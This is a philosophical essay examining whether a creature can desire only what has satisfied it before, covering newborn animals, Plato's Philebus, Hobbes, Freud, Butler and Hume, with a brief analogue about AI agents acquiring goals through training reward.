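# Whether a desire requires prior satisfaction

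## What the claim says and four ways to read it

To desire something is to want it, whether it is tea, company, or the safe return of a friend. Some philosophers and psychologists have held that a creature cannot desire a thing until that thing has satisfied it or its ancestors. Others have made a different claim, which readers easily confuse with the first, that a natural desire occurs only where something exists to satisfy it. Plato, in the *Philebus* (Fowler's translation, 1925), asked how someone who is empty for the first time could have any grasp of being full. A related modern question is whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can acquire only the goals that its training rewarded.

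A newborn rat that is dehydrated for the first time needs water, but whether it also wants water is less clear. *Effects of prior experience with dehydration and water on the time course* (Myers and Hall, 2001) reports that dehydration makes rats as young as two days old swallow more of the water that an experimenter runs into their mouths. Yet dehydrated rats of weaning age do not look for water until they have learned to, according to *The Acquisition of an Appetite*. So the dehydrated newborn drinks more readily when given water, but it probably would not go looking for it.

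### Desire, need, reflex and drive

A desire, as the term is used here, is a state that disposes a creature to bring something about, and that thing is the object of the desire. This is close to the action-based theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes as the most widely held account. On a more careful version of that theory, to desire something is to be ready to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The reference to belief excludes tendencies that aren't desires. A woman who stutters tends to act in such a way that she stutters, but nobody concludes that she wants to. Pettit's *Desire* (1998) likewise defines a desire by its role, together with belief, in producing action, and doesn't require any particular feeling.

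The stutter also helps distinguish desire from reflex, which is a fixed response to a stimulus. If a pup sucks at whatever touches its lips, and keeps sucking the same way whether or not milk comes, the sucking is a reflex. A creature with a desire tends to try another way of getting what it wants when the usual one fails.

A need is different again. Whether a creature has one seems to be a plain matter of fact, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that people want things they do not need, while young children often do not want the food they do need. *To Have a Need* (Colton 2023) holds that to need something is for the expected quality of one's life to depend on it in a certain way. On that account, a creature can need something without aiming at anything. The encyclopedia's entry also distinguishes the standing need for water that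 every animal has from the pressing need of an animal that is short of it now, and the newborn has the pressing kind for the first time.

Hunter, in *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, rejects the gap between needing and wanting. Hunter argues that for X to want Y is simply for X to lack Y and need it, where a thing's needs depend on what it takes to be a good thing of its kind. On this account, a thirsty geranium wants water and a rusting gear wants oil. If Hunter is right, the newborn wants water too, and the claim that wanting depends on past satisfaction is false, since a new gear can want oil before anyone has oiled it. But this doesn't refute the claim as its proponents mean it. They are talking about a state that has an object and moves the creature, whereas Hunter expressly denies that wanting in this sense is a mental state, is about anything, or has any special connection to motivation.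 Hunter has some sympathy with the idea that "want" and "desire" have several meanings, of which the account captures one. That seems the best way to take the account, which describes unmet needs well.

Drive lies between need and desire. Young and Brown's *Drives* describes a physiological drive, such as thirst, as a persisting organic condition that arouses, sustains and regulates behaviour. Macmillan's *6.1 General Principles of Motivation* says that an animal with a stronger drive will work harder for its goal or put up with more discomfort. Psychologists have not used the word uniformly. Carl Warden defined drive as persisting goal-oriented behaviour, which makes a goal part of the definition. Without the goal, a drive is a push with no object. A dehydrated pup might grow restless and mouth everything within reach, although nothing in it identifies water as the thing to get.

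Researchers distinguish appetitive behaviour, which is seeking and approaching a thing, from consummatory behaviour, which is consuming a thing already at hand by sucking, licking or swallowing. The newborn rat's extra swallowing is consummatory. Appetitive behaviour is better evidence of desire, because the animal is working towards something it does not yet have. It is not conclusive, because some creatures move towards light or moisture automatically, a response called a taxis. Rolls, in *Motivation Explained*, distinguishes a motivational state from a taxis or a simple approach response.

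The serious dispute is about intrinsic desires, which are for something at least partly for its own sake, rather than instrumental desires, which are for something as a means. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because it will make for good skiing on her trip. People can easily have instrumental desires for things they have never tried. Someone who has never taken a painkiller can want one as soon as she hears that it stops headaches. The claim that every desire depends on past satisfaction therefore fails, unless its defender traces the satisfaction back to the end that the means serves, which in her case is relief from pain.

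### Fulfilment, felt satisfaction and reward

"Satisfaction" is an ambiguous word, and much of the plausibility of the claim comes from the ambiguity.

Satisfaction can mean fulfilment, where the desired state of affairs comes about whether or not the creature notices. Heathwood says explicitly that the standard notion requires no feeling. Suppose the skier cancels her trip and it snows anyway. Her desire for snow is fulfilled, even if she never finds out and gets no good from it. Philosophers often use "satisfied" in this sense. *Desire's Own Reasons*, for example, treats a desire for x as satisfied just in case x obtains.

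It can also mean felt satisfaction, the pleasure or relief a creature experiences when it gets what it wanted or needed. A person can have this feeling without getting what she wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire gives the example of someone who wants to win an Olympic gold medal and is tricked into believing she has won. She may be delighted, but her desire remains unfulfilled.

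Psychologists and computer scientists use "reward" to mean an event or signal that makes the behaviour or computation leading to it more likely in future, whether or not a creature feels it. Whether reward and pleasure are the same thing in animals is an empirical question, and philosophers have disagreed about it. Carolyn Morillo identified episodes of pleasure with the release of dopamine by a brain structure known as the reward system. Timothy Schroeder replied that the output of this structure is a form of unconscious learning, and that pleasure is one of its effects. The encyclopedia cites findings that rats without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes, and that some drugs cause pleasure without going through it. Those findings favour Schroeder on this point, since pleasure cannot be identical with activity in a system if it can occur without that system.

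One familiar kind of argument is that every desire aims at its own satisfaction, satisfaction is a pleasure, and no creature can aim at a pleasure it has never had, so no creature can desire what has never pleased it. The first premise is close to a truism if "satisfaction" means fulfilment, but the second is true only of felt satisfaction. If the word keeps one meaning throughout, the argument needs a further reason to think that a creature aiming at a drink must be aiming at the pleasure of drinking. A similar argument from psychology is that behaviour that nothing rewards dies out, so a desire that nothing has satisfied cannot exist. But that premise concerns which behaviour persists and does not explain why the creature made its first attempt.

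### The four versions

With the terms fixed, the claim divides into four:

- The personal-history version: a creature can desire a thing only if that thing has satisfied it before.
- The ancestral version: a creature can desire a thing only if such desires found satisfaction in the history that produced it.
- The existence version: a natural desire occurs only if something that can satisfy it exists.
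- The training version: an artificial agent acquires a goal only if pursuing that goal led to reward in its training.

Each of these gives a necessary condition, so a counterexample has to be a desire that is present while the condition is absent. A child who has enjoyed chocolate and no longer wants any is not a counterexample. The kind of counterexample needed also depends on how strong "can" is. A coherent imaginary creature is enough to refute a conceptual claim, but refuting a causal claim about how animals develop requires a real animal.

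A counterexample to the personal-history version would be an animal that seeks something for its own sake even though that thing has never satisfied it. "Satisfied" here has to mean that the thing met a need or gave pleasure or relief. If it meant that the thing fulfilled an earlier desire for it, this version would imply that no creature could have a first desire.

A counterexample to the ancestral version would have to be a desire that is new in the lineage, either because of a mutation or because its object is new. The encyclopedia's example of a desire that is plainly not innate is Ben's intrinsic desire for the success of the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, which none of his remote ancestors had. A defender will answer that Ben has an ancient desire for his own group to succeed, and that only its target is new.

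A natural desire that nothing could satisfy would refute the existence version, whose best-known defender is C. S. Lewis. The desire that pi be a rational number is impossible to fulfil, but hardly anyone would call it natural, and some philosophers would call it a wish rather than a desire. The existence version therefore needs a definition of "natural" that picks out desires belonging to the creature's constitution without reference to whether anything exists that would satisfy them. Otherwise the version would be true by definition and uninformative.

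Finally, the training version would be false if an artificial agent reliably pursued a goal in new situations even though pursuing that goal had never brought it reward in training. A goal that the designers did not intend is not enough to refute it. Suppose they reward an agent for leaving mazes in which the exit is always green, and it comes to pursue green things. Pursuing green things led to reward in training, so this case is consistent with the training version.

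Some of these versions imply others. If water has satisfied a rat, then water has existed, but many things that could satisfy the rat never have. So if either the personal-history version or the ancestral version is true, every natural desire has had a satisfier at some time. That satisfier may no longer exist, since a bird may crave the fruit of a tree that has died out. The inference fails if satisfaction is only a feeling, because the imaginary medallist delighted in a victory that never happened. If satisfaction requires more than the feeling, a natural desire for which no satisfier has ever existed would refute all three versions about creatures. A newborn's desire for water it has never tasted would refute only the personal-history version.

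### Acquaintance, kinds and particulars

Prior acquaintance is weaker than prior satisfaction, since it requires only having encountered the object before, whether or not it satisfied anything. The difference matters for newborn mammals because they have swallowed fluid before birth. Brace, Anderson and Cheung (2014), in *Ovine fetal swallowing responses to polyhydramnios*, measured an average of about 299 millilitres of amniotic fluid a day in fetal sheep late in gestation. Human fetuses swallow it too, but their fluid balance depends essentially on diffusion, osmosis and active transport, according to *An observational study of associations among maternal fluids during parturition, neonatal output*. A newborn lamb is therefore well acquainted with swallowing liquid, but it is doubtful whether any of that liquid ever relieved a shortage. A need can also be met without acquaintance, as when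 a vet rehydrates an unconscious calf through a drip without the calf ever encountering water as something to drink.

This affects what an argument can prove. If a creature must have some idea of a thing to want it, that might support a requirement of acquaintance, but supporting a requirement of satisfaction takes another premise.

In the personal-history version, "thing" must mean a kind of thing, since people often want a particular cup of tea that nobody has drunk before. But it is unclear how wide that kind may be. A child's first mango is a new fruit, but it is also sweet, a food, and something nice. If a defender may always appeal to a wider kind that has satisfied the child before, nothing could count against the version.

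The remedy is to settle what would fulfil the desire before looking at the creature's history. The encyclopedia does this for Nora, who wants tea, by asking whether she would have what she wants if she possessed a cup but never drank it, if she drank one at some time in her life, or only if she drank one soon. It suggests that there is a fact of the matter, both for Nora and for an owl that wants a vole. For the child, the test is whether a biscuit would do just as well as the mango. If it would, she wanted something sweet and has a history with sweet things. If she pushes the biscuit away and keeps reaching for the mango, she wanted a narrower kind of thing, and only her history with that kind is relevant.

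### The newborn under each version

Anyone who accepts the personal-history version has to deny that the newborn rat wants water. On this view, the pup has a need and perhaps a drive, and its swallowing is a reflex that dehydration strengthens. That description fits the observations, but so does a weak or unskilled desire. The main definitions of desire don't support the denial. A pup could be disposed to work for water, or to take pleasure in getting it, before it has ever had any, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. So the personal-history version does not follow from theories that define desire by dispositions to action or to pleasure. It needs an extra premise, such as that no state of the pup can be about water until water has left some trace in it. Schroeder's theory leaves more room for that premise, because it holds that to desire something is to use representations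 of it to drive reward-based learning, and a newborn may have no representation of water, although it might have inherited one.

The ancestral version allows for that. The pup descends from an unbroken line of animals that drank and lived, so it meets the condition. This does not show that the pup wants water, only that its lack of experience does not rule out the desire. The existence version is even more permissive, because it requires only that there is water in the world. A pup born in the middle of a desert meets that condition, as does one born beside a stream.

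The training version does not apply to rats, but a similar case is a robot whose battery runs low for the first time. If its engineers kept the battery charged throughout training and never rewarded the robot for docking, then on the training version it has not acquired recharging as a goal, however badly it needs power. It might still head for the charger if it has some other goal and can work out that a flat battery would interfere with it. The training version must therefore be restricted, like the personal-history version, to goals that an agent pursues for their own sake.

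## Plato's argument that a first thirst has no object

Plato's *Philebus* is a dialogue about whether pleasure or reason does more to make a human life good. To explain how someone who is still parched can enjoy looking forward to a drink, Socrates gives an account of desire (34c–35d). On the usual interpretation, this account commits him to the personal-history version for thirst and hunger, which means that a creature that has never drunk can be dry and in pain but does not yet want anything.

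Just before the argument, Socrates defines perception and memory (Fowler translation, Perseus). Perception happens when soul and body undergo a change together. Memory is the preservation of a perception. So nobody can remember what she never perceived, and a bodily change too slight to reach the soul leaves nothing to remember.

The argument itself has these steps:

1. To be thirsty is to be running empty, and thirst is a desire.
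2. What the thirsty person desires is not drink but being filled with drink, which is the opposite of what she is going through.
3. Whoever desires something must be in touch with it through some part of herself.
4. Her body is not in touch with being filled, because it is running empty.
5. That leaves her soul, which could be in touch with being filled only through perception or memory.
6. She is not perceiving it now, since it is not happening.
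7. So her soul is in touch with it through memory.

Socrates infers that the body has no desires at all, and that every impulse to act comes from the soul.

The second step, that thirst is a desire to be filled with drink, departs from the *Republic*, where Plato had described thirst as a desire for drink and nothing further. Ganson (2001), in *Appetitive Desire in Later Plato*, argues that Plato changed his mind in the *Philebus* because he wanted to say what thirst, hunger and sexual desire have in common. The change also protects the argument from an easy reply. If thirst were simply for drink, a baby might be put in touch with its object just by seeing a bottle it had never drunk from. But a baby that is still empty can't perceive being filled.

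### The puzzle at 35a

Just after the second step, Socrates asks how someone who is empty for the first time could grasp being full, by perception or by memory, when he does not feel it now and never has. Protarchus, who is answering Socrates's questions, replies that he could not. Yet the two have just agreed that whoever is empty desires to be filled, and they go on to agree that whoever desires to be filled remembers being full. Someone thirsty for the first time is empty, so he should desire to be filled and therefore remember something that has never happened to him.

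Translators differ over the phrase that creates the puzzle. The version on Perseus has a man "who is empty at first", while Benjamin Jowett's, on Elpenor, has him "empty for the first time". *Plato's Recollection Argument in the Philebus* (Iwata 2018) reports that two scholars take the Greek to mean "first of all", which would make this a question about thirsty people in general. The choice of translation matters less because Socrates also says in the same sentence that the person has never felt full before.

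Commentators have found three ways out. Each gives the newborn a different history, and each therefore has a different consequence for the personal-history version.

### Desire begins after the first drink

Most scholars, including Dorothea Frede and Verity Harte, think that Protarchus is right and that Socrates agrees with him. On their reading, a person who is empty for the first time does not desire to be filled until something has filled him and he remembers what it was like. The later steps of the argument are about people who already have such a memory.

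J. C. B. Gosling takes this view in the notes to a 1975 translation of Plato. He holds that someone who desires to quench a thirst must have kept an earlier perception of quenching, recall it, and move towards being filled. The first emptying shows that a bodily lack is not enough for desire, because the lack is present without the desire. Shaw, in *Plato on Pleasure and Pain*, similarly distinguishes the pain of dehydration from thirst, which requires earlier experience of how drink relieves that pain. Plato's other dialogues treat the pain and the thirst as the same. Ganson also holds that the feeling of becoming empty triggers a memory of the opposite feeling, and that the creature craves what it remembers as pleasant.

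Plato's view here is almost exactly the personal-history version described in the previous section, and it requires the earlier satisfaction to have been felt. The unconscious calf on a drip, for instance, would have no perception for memory to preserve. An animal must also take its first felt drink without desiring it, presumably by reflex.

But Plato's claim is much narrower than the general one. Gosling points out that the Greek word for desire here, *epithumia*, covers only cases where someone wants to remedy a lack they feel. It would not apply to a child's spontaneous desire to paint a blank wall. In *The Shape of the Dialogue as a Whole*, an interview with Fitch, Harte says she would now write "appetitive desire" to make the restriction explicit. So even if the argument is sound, it does not show that people can want only what has satisfied them before.

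Gosling also points out that the text does not settle whether Plato is defining the word "desires" or explaining what causes desires. On the first reading, anyone who desires a drink must by definition have had an earlier lack removed. Gosling thinks it anachronistic to ask which Plato meant, because Plato does not usually separate the two. A modern defender has to choose, because different counterexamples would refute each claim.

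Heinrichs describes a modern parallel in the work of Giulia Sissa, who reads the *Philebus* alongside the memoirs of drug addicts. Sissa holds that nobody desires a drug before the first dose, which always comes by accident, through somebody's suggestion or on medical advice. That is hard to believe as a general rule, because people do go looking for drugs they have only heard about, and a handful of memoirs cannot show otherwise. Sissa's claim is more plausible for an addict's craving, the kind of desire that most resembles thirst.

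Iwata has three objections to the majority reading. First, Socrates says without qualification that whoever is empty desires to be filled, and it would be careless to make an exception in the next line without signalling it. The Greek particle that joins the two lines marks a new stage in the argument and does not mean "but". Second, the rest of the argument is about people who have a desire, so the question about the first emptying would be a digression if it concerned someone without one. Third, Socrates does not need that question to show that the body does not desire, because he shows this a few lines later.

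These two objections are not very strong. Socrates does not correct Protarchus's flat "no", and philosophers often make a point with an example before they argue for it. The third objection, that Plato says elsewhere that people have these desires from birth, is better. At *Phaedrus* 237d, Socrates contrasts an inborn desire for pleasures with an acquired judgement about what is best, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because he soon takes back the speech it comes from. The *Laws* (782d–783a) is harder to dismiss. There the main speaker says that all animals desire food and drink as soon as they are born. Plato may have said different things in different works, and Ganson's account of thirst shows that he sometimes did. But the *Laws* and the *Philebus* are both late dialogues, so a change of mind between them is less likely.

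### The newborn remembers having been full

According to Iwata, Sylvain Delcomminette and James Warren think the thirsty person remembers the state of being full, not the process of filling. A newborn who is empty for the first time was full until then, so he can remember that state and want it back even though he has never had a drink.

If this is right, Plato rejects the personal-history version and keeps only a requirement of prior acquaintance. The baby's earlier fullness did not satisfy him, since he lacked nothing at the time, but it acquainted him with the state he now misses. He wants to be full again, but he still has no idea of water.

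But by Socrates's own definitions, the baby has nothing to remember. Memory preserves perceptions, perception requires a change that reaches the soul, and a body in balance is not undergoing one. Socrates says more than once that this balanced state involves neither pleasure nor pain. A later line (41c) describes the soul as desiring "states" opposite to the body's, but Iwata takes this as a loose way of saying that the soul desires to return to them. Iwata's objection seems decisive against reading Plato as saying that the baby remembers being in balance, since Plato defined memory only a page earlier in order to explain desire.

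It is less damaging to the idea itself. Someone can fail to notice a refrigerator's hum until it stops, and then have some idea of how the room sounded before. A newborn might likewise notice fullness only when it is lost. But that would require a kind of memory that Socrates's definition rules out.

### The memory is innate

Iwata's own solution is that Socrates disagrees with Protarchus. Newborns do want food and drink, so they must somehow be in touch with being filled. Socrates asks at 35a how that is possible, and answers a few lines later that their souls carry a memory of being filled from before birth. On this reading the passage resembles the argument of the *Meno*, where a slave boy works out a geometrical truth that nobody has taught him and Socrates infers that he already had the knowledge.

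Iwata draws the content of this memory from the *Timaeus*, Plato's account of how the gods made the world and the first human beings. When the gods put an immortal soul into a body, streams of nourishment begin to flow violently in and out (42a–43b). The soul feels pain when these streams disrupt the body's natural condition and pleasure when they restore it. The gods also build a mortal kind of soul that contains pleasure, pain, perception and an appetite that will try anything (69c–d). Later they create sexual desire (90e–91a), and Iwata thinks it unlikely that Plato meant that people acquire this desire only after having sex. The memory is therefore of filling in general, and a baby still has to learn which things will fill it.

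Whether this refutes the personal-history version depends on whose history counts. If only the life that begins at birth counts, the version is false, because the baby desires a drink before any drink has satisfied it. But the principle behind it survives, because something was filled, and felt it, before anything desired to be filled. The *Timaeus* puts perception before appetite. Iwata concedes that the story is about the first human beings and strictly leaves open how later generations get their appetites. If they inherit them, the result is close to the ancestral version, with gods in place of evolution.

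The weak point is the step of combining the two dialogues to infer an innate memory of being filled. In the *Philebus* Plato says that desire depends on memory but never says that the memory is innate. In the *Timaeus* he says that appetite is built into us but, as Iwata acknowledges, gives memory no part in producing it.

Before the argument about desire, Socrates distinguishes memory from recollection, in which the soul recovers by itself what it once experienced together with the body. In *Prazer e memória no Filebo*, Marques (2014) infers that this cannot be the recollection of the *Meno*, whose objects the soul grasped before it had a body. This counts against the parallel with the slave boy, but it does not rule out innate memory of bodily pleasures, since on Iwata's account the soul already had a body, or the beginnings of one, when it felt them.

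Iwata claims one more advantage, which concerns the word *archē* in Socrates's conclusion. The word can mean a rule or an origin, and the translators differ here too. Fowler has "ruling principle", Jowett's version on Elpenor has "moving principle", and Harte prefers "rule". If desires come from earlier drinks, the soul is not the origin of action, because drinking involves the body. Iwata answers that an innate memory comes before any drink, so the soul can be the origin. But that memory itself came from streams of nourishment flowing through a body, so the same problem arises.

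The majority reading remains the most natural one for the *Philebus* on its own, because it accepts Protarchus's answer as it stands and does not assume a memory that the dialogue never mentions. But the *Laws* makes it doubtful that Plato consistently believed what that reading attributes to him.

### Does contact require perception or memory?

All three readings keep the fifth step, which Plato does not argue for. Socrates asks whether the soul could be in touch with being filled by any means other than memory, Protarchus can't think of one, and they move on.

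The step is appealing partly because "in touch" can mean two things. If it means having the thing in mind, the third step is plausible, because a desire has an object and it seems the desirer must somehow represent it. If it means having met the thing, the fifth step is nearly true by definition, since we ordinarily meet things by perceiving them and remember only what we have met. The argument works only if both steps are true in the same sense of the phrase. So the question is whether a creature can have something in mind that it has never met.

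Two good tests are the wish to taste a fruit whose flavour is entirely unknown to the person who wants it, and the wish to prove a theorem that nobody has proved. Andrew Wiles was ten when he read about Fermat's Last Theorem in a library book and wanted to prove it. No proof existed then for him or anyone else to have perceived, and his own appeared in 1995.

#### Recombined ideas

David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), remarked that we can think of a golden mountain by joining two ideas we already have, gold and mountain. Someone could want to own a golden mountain in the same way, without ever having seen one.

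Plato's account can allow for desires for things a person has never had. Later in the *Philebus*, Socrates describes people who enjoy picturing themselves with wealth that they will never have. As Shaw reads the dialogue, the pleasure of imagining wealth depends on the pleasures that wealth would bring, and these all trace back to basic pleasures of the body or of learning. A defender of Plato can therefore say that memory supplies the parts of what is desired, even where it does not supply the whole. This position is sensible, but it concedes a good deal, because if only the parts have to be familiar, a creature can want something that has never satisfied it.

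The fruit shows how far recombination can go. If a friend says that it tastes like a pear with some lemon in it, the listener can imagine that and want it. If the flavour is unlike anything she knows, she has no parts to build it from. Hume held in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that nobody can form a just idea of the taste of a pineapple without having tasted one. He allowed one exception, that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could probably imagine the missing shade. By the same reasoning, the listener might be able to imagine a flavour between two familiar ones, but not an altogether new one.

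Recombination also fails to explain Wiles's desire to prove the theorem. If he could have assembled the proof at age ten from ideas he already had, he would not have needed to look for it.

#### Desire under a description

A person can also pick out a thing by describing it, without knowing what it is like. Someone who has only seen a fruit on a stall can want to try "the taste of that fruit", and the description identifies a flavour. "A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem" identifies what Wiles wanted, and anyone who understands what a proof is has a fair idea of what would count as success. Both desires have definite objects, even though the person who has the desire has not perceived the object and does not remember it.

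The fruit-lover has no doubt enjoyed new tastes before, and the young mathematician has enjoyed solving problems. But by the test from the previous section, these experiences satisfied the same desire only if something else of the wider kind would do just as well now. A boy who wants to prove Fermat's Last Theorem won't be content with a proof of something else. His earlier successes explain why he likes mathematics, but they aren't what he now wants. The fruit-lover may want only novelty, which she has probably enjoyed before, but somebody who has wondered for years about this particular fruit wants something more specific.

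Plato could also extend the *Meno* and reply that the mathematician's soul already contains the proof of the theorem. This reply doesn't cover people who want to prove something false. For centuries geometers tried to construct a square equal in area to a given circle using only a straightedge and compass, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann showed that it cannot be done. They wanted the construction as much as Wiles wanted his proof, but no such construction existed for their souls to remember.

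The desire for a proof does not fit the model of thirst either. Warren (2010) observes that not knowing something is not in itself painful, so learning it need not be a relief. Plato agrees, since Socrates treats learning as filling a lack that does not hurt. Harte tells Fitch that it would be artificial to model the pursuit of knowledge on literal thirst. So the theorem does not refute what Plato says about appetites, but it does refute the general principle that the mind can reach only what it has perceived or remembers, which the unrestricted personal-history version depends on.

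Description might even explain how a first thirst can have an object. A creature in discomfort could want whatever will stop *this*, where "this" is a feeling it has right now. Socrates comes close to this view when he says that the thirsty person desires the opposite of what he feels. An empty creature can identify being filled as "the opposite of this" without remembering having been filled. Thomas De Quincey, whom Sissa discusses, first took opium for an agonising pain in his face. He wanted the pain to stop, though he did not yet want opium for its own sake.

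There are two limits to this. First, De Quincey wanted relief, and a thirsty newborn with the same kind of desire would be as content with an anaesthetic as with water. Second, whoever has the desire must be able to form the description. De Quincey had the idea of a pain stopping, perhaps because earlier pains had stopped. It is much less clear that a newborn has that idea, or the idea of an opposite.

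#### An inborn orientation

The remaining possibility is that the newborn has nothing in mind. When its body lacks water, it moves in ways that tend to end with a drink. Nothing in it represents water or being filled, so there is no need to explain how it is in contact with either. This view denies the third step, that whoever desires something must be in contact with it.

Ganson finds a similar idea in Plato. Appetites serve the health of the body, but the appetitive part of the soul knows nothing about health. The gods understood this purpose and built the creature accordingly. Ganson compares this part of the soul to a watchdog that gives the alarm without knowing what the alarm is for. Plato still thinks that the creature aims at pleasure, and that it has to remember this pleasure. But if the gods could direct an appetite towards health without giving the creature any idea of health,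 they could presumably have directed it towards drinking without giving it any idea of drinking.

The action-based theory could still count such an orientation as a desire, provided that it is more flexible than a reflex.

Such an orientation does little to explain the other two cases. A general tendency to put new things in the mouth might lead a child to the fruit, but it would not explain a wish for that fruit in particular. Nobody has an inborn tendency that singles out Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles had to understand the statement before he could want to prove it.

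The fifth step is therefore false of people who can describe what they want. But a newborn probably can't describe anything, so Plato could still be right that its first thirst has no object. Some dehydrated young rats do not look for water until they have learned to, which is consistent with his claim.

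## Which comes first, the desire or the satisfaction

If a first thirst has no object, then a creature's first drink must come before its first desire for a drink. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, thought that all wishing begins with a satisfaction that the infant did not wish for. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century Anglican clergyman, argued that desire comes first, because nobody could enjoy a meal without already having an appetite for food. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume thought that some desires come before any satisfaction and others after it.

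### Hobbes's short list of inborn appetites

Hobbes, in the sixth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), treats desire as a kind of motion. In his view, walking and speaking begin with movements inside the body that are too small to see. When these movements tend towards the thing that caused them, he calls them appetite or desire. He says that voluntary movement always depends on a prior thought of where to go and what to do. Since he takes such thoughts to be the remains of earlier sensations, one might expect him to agree with Plato that a newborn cannot want something it has never experienced.

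Hobbes thinks that people are born with a few appetites, including those for food and for excretion. The rest are appetites for particular things, which people acquire by trying the things themselves or seeing their effects on others. So a child is born with an appetite for food, but acquires an appetite for oysters by eating some or watching somebody else enjoy them. Hobbes says that people can desire no more than to "taste and try" a thing they know nothing about.

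This is much weaker than the personal-history version. Hunger does not require an earlier meal, and the oysters may have satisfied only other people. Even the wish to taste and try is a desire for something that has never satisfied the person wishing. Hobbes also says that people have a passion for knowing why and how things happen, and he ranks the delight of curiosity above any bodily pleasure.

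He says people can be averse to things without knowing whether those things will hurt them, but he gives no reason why aversion should need less experience than desire. Caution makes sense, because an unknown berry could kill someone and she loses only a snack by leaving it alone. But if she can have the berry in mind well enough to avoid it, she can presumably want it too.

Hobbes remarks that some inborn appetites are really aversions to something people feel in their bodies. He probably means only the urge to excrete. If the remark also covers hunger, then a hungry newborn only wants a feeling to stop, as De Quincey did with the pain in his face.

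### Freud's hungry infant

In *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900), Freud makes the fullest case that satisfaction comes before desire. He believed that every dream fulfils a wish, and he needed an account of wishes to explain why.

Freud supposes that the mind began as a reflex apparatus, which got rid of any stimulation at once by moving. That works for a stimulus that soon passes, but hunger comes from inside and persists. A hungry baby screams and kicks but stays hungry. When somebody feeds it, the hunger stops, and Freud calls this an experience of satisfaction. Part of the experience is a perception of nourishment, and the baby keeps a memory image of that perception, linked to its memory of being hungry. The next time it is hungry, the link produces an impulse to revive the image and bring back the perception, and so restore the situation in which it was satisfied. Freud calls such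 an impulse a wish.

Freud suggests that wishing originally led to hallucinating the perception, which is the quickest way to bring it back. But an imagined feed leaves the baby hungry, so a second mental system develops. It stops short of hallucination, holds on to the memory image, and uses voluntary movement to find the real thing. Freud regards all later thinking as a longer route to the same end.

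Under Freud's definition, the baby's first scream cannot express a wish, because the baby has no earlier satisfaction to repeat. Someone who thinks the first scream does express a desire for milk can accept most of Freud's account and use "desire" more broadly.

Freud's definition is also a problem, because it says that a wish is fulfilled when the perception reappears. By that definition, the hallucinating baby gets exactly what it wishes for, yet it still has to find real milk. Freud can answer that hunger drives the baby and memory only directs it. But the real feed and the imagined one both match the memory, and only the real one ends the hunger. So both relief and resemblance to the past must be guiding the baby's behaviour.

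Some of Freud's own cases fit the definition badly. He traced one patient's hysterical vomiting to a wish, dating from puberty, to be continuously pregnant and have innumerable children. No such thing had ever satisfied her. He might have looked for an earlier source, since he held that the wish behind a dream always goes back to infancy. He admitted he could not prove this in every case. But if a first feed can eventually give rise to a wish for innumerable children, requiring an earlier satisfaction hardly limits what people can wish for.

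Freud's account of the infant is part of a theory about dreams, and he did not claim to have observed the stages it describes. He says that the early reflex stage rests on hypotheses that need support from elsewhere, and that nothing prevents us from assuming the hallucinating stage. The infant's first feed, like Plato's first emptying, is assumed rather than observed.

### Butler's argument from the stone

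Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), was arguing against the view that people always act from self-love. He distinguished self-love, which is a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular appetites and passions for external things, such as food, honour or another person's good. His argument that the second kind really do aim at external things takes up two sentences of the eleventh sermon. Spelled out, it runs:

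1. People get more pleasure from eating food than from swallowing a stone.
2. They could not do so unless they had an appetite for the one and not for the other.
3. So the appetite must be there before the pleasure, which depends on it.
4. An appetite that a pleasure depends on cannot be an appetite for that same pleasure.
5. So the appetite is for the food itself.

Butler does not state the fourth step, and he cares most about the fifth. The third step matters most for the order of desire and satisfaction. If it is true, the first meal anyone enjoys satisfies an appetite that no meal has satisfied before, so the personal-history version is false.

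The second premise is the weak point. Food and stones affect the tongue and stomach differently, which could explain why only food is pleasant, whether or not the person has an appetite for either. People also enjoy many things they had no desire for. Someone walking past a garden while thinking about something else may catch the scent of lilac and be delighted. Henry Sidgwick raised this objection in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), noting that many pleasures of sight, hearing and smell seem to have no connection with any earlier desire.

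Butler might reply that she must at least have had a liking for such scents. According to the glossary in a modern edition of Butler's *Five Sermons* (2010), an "affection" in his sense includes what a person likes as well as what she hungers for. That makes the premise much easier to defend, because anyone who enjoys lilac likes it in some sense. But a person can have this liking for years before she first smells lilac, and it doesn't lead her to look for any. Such a liking would count as a desire on a theory that defines desire as a disposition to take pleasure in something, but not on the action-based theory.

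### Hume on revenge and praise

In *Of the direct passions*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume accepts both orders. He says that desire ordinarily arises from pleasure or the prospect of it. A suit of fine clothes pleases people by its beauty, and the pleasure makes them want the suit. But he adds that some desires come from an instinct he cannot explain. His examples are hunger, lust, a few other bodily appetites, and the desires to see enemies punished and friends happy. He says these desires produce pleasure and pain rather than proceed from them.

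In *Of Self-love*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry*, Hume says that hunger and thirst come before any enjoyment of the senses and send people straight after food and drink. Eating then gives pleasure, which can become the object of a second desire, so a child who first wants to eat may later also want the pleasure of eating. *Hume's Two Enquiries* (2020) suggests that Butler's arguments at least cemented Hume's eventual rejection of egoism and may have inspired it, so Hume's agreement with Butler here is not independent support.

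Hume's best examples concern praise and revenge rather than food. He observes that praise gives no delight to someone without vanity, and that the punishment of an adversary means nothing to someone who isn't angry. The smell of lilac can please a person who had no desire for it, because it acts on her nose. News that a rival has lost his job has no such direct effect, so it pleases her only if she already had something against him. Butler's second premise is therefore much more plausible for revenge, fame and friendship than for tastes and smells.

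A child's first wish for revenge is a difficult case for the personal-history version. Seeing the culprit punished cannot have satisfied her earlier, because she bore no grudge then. A defender could say that hitting back has relieved her anger before and that revenge is a more developed form of it. But an angry child who hits back for the first time already seems to want to hurt somebody.

Hume says that if people had no appetites apart from self-love, they would feel "few and slender" pains and pleasures. Because he says few rather than none, he seems to concede that some pleasures do not depend on an earlier appetite. This fits badly with his claim that the appetites precede all sensual enjoyment.

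### Gratification and relief

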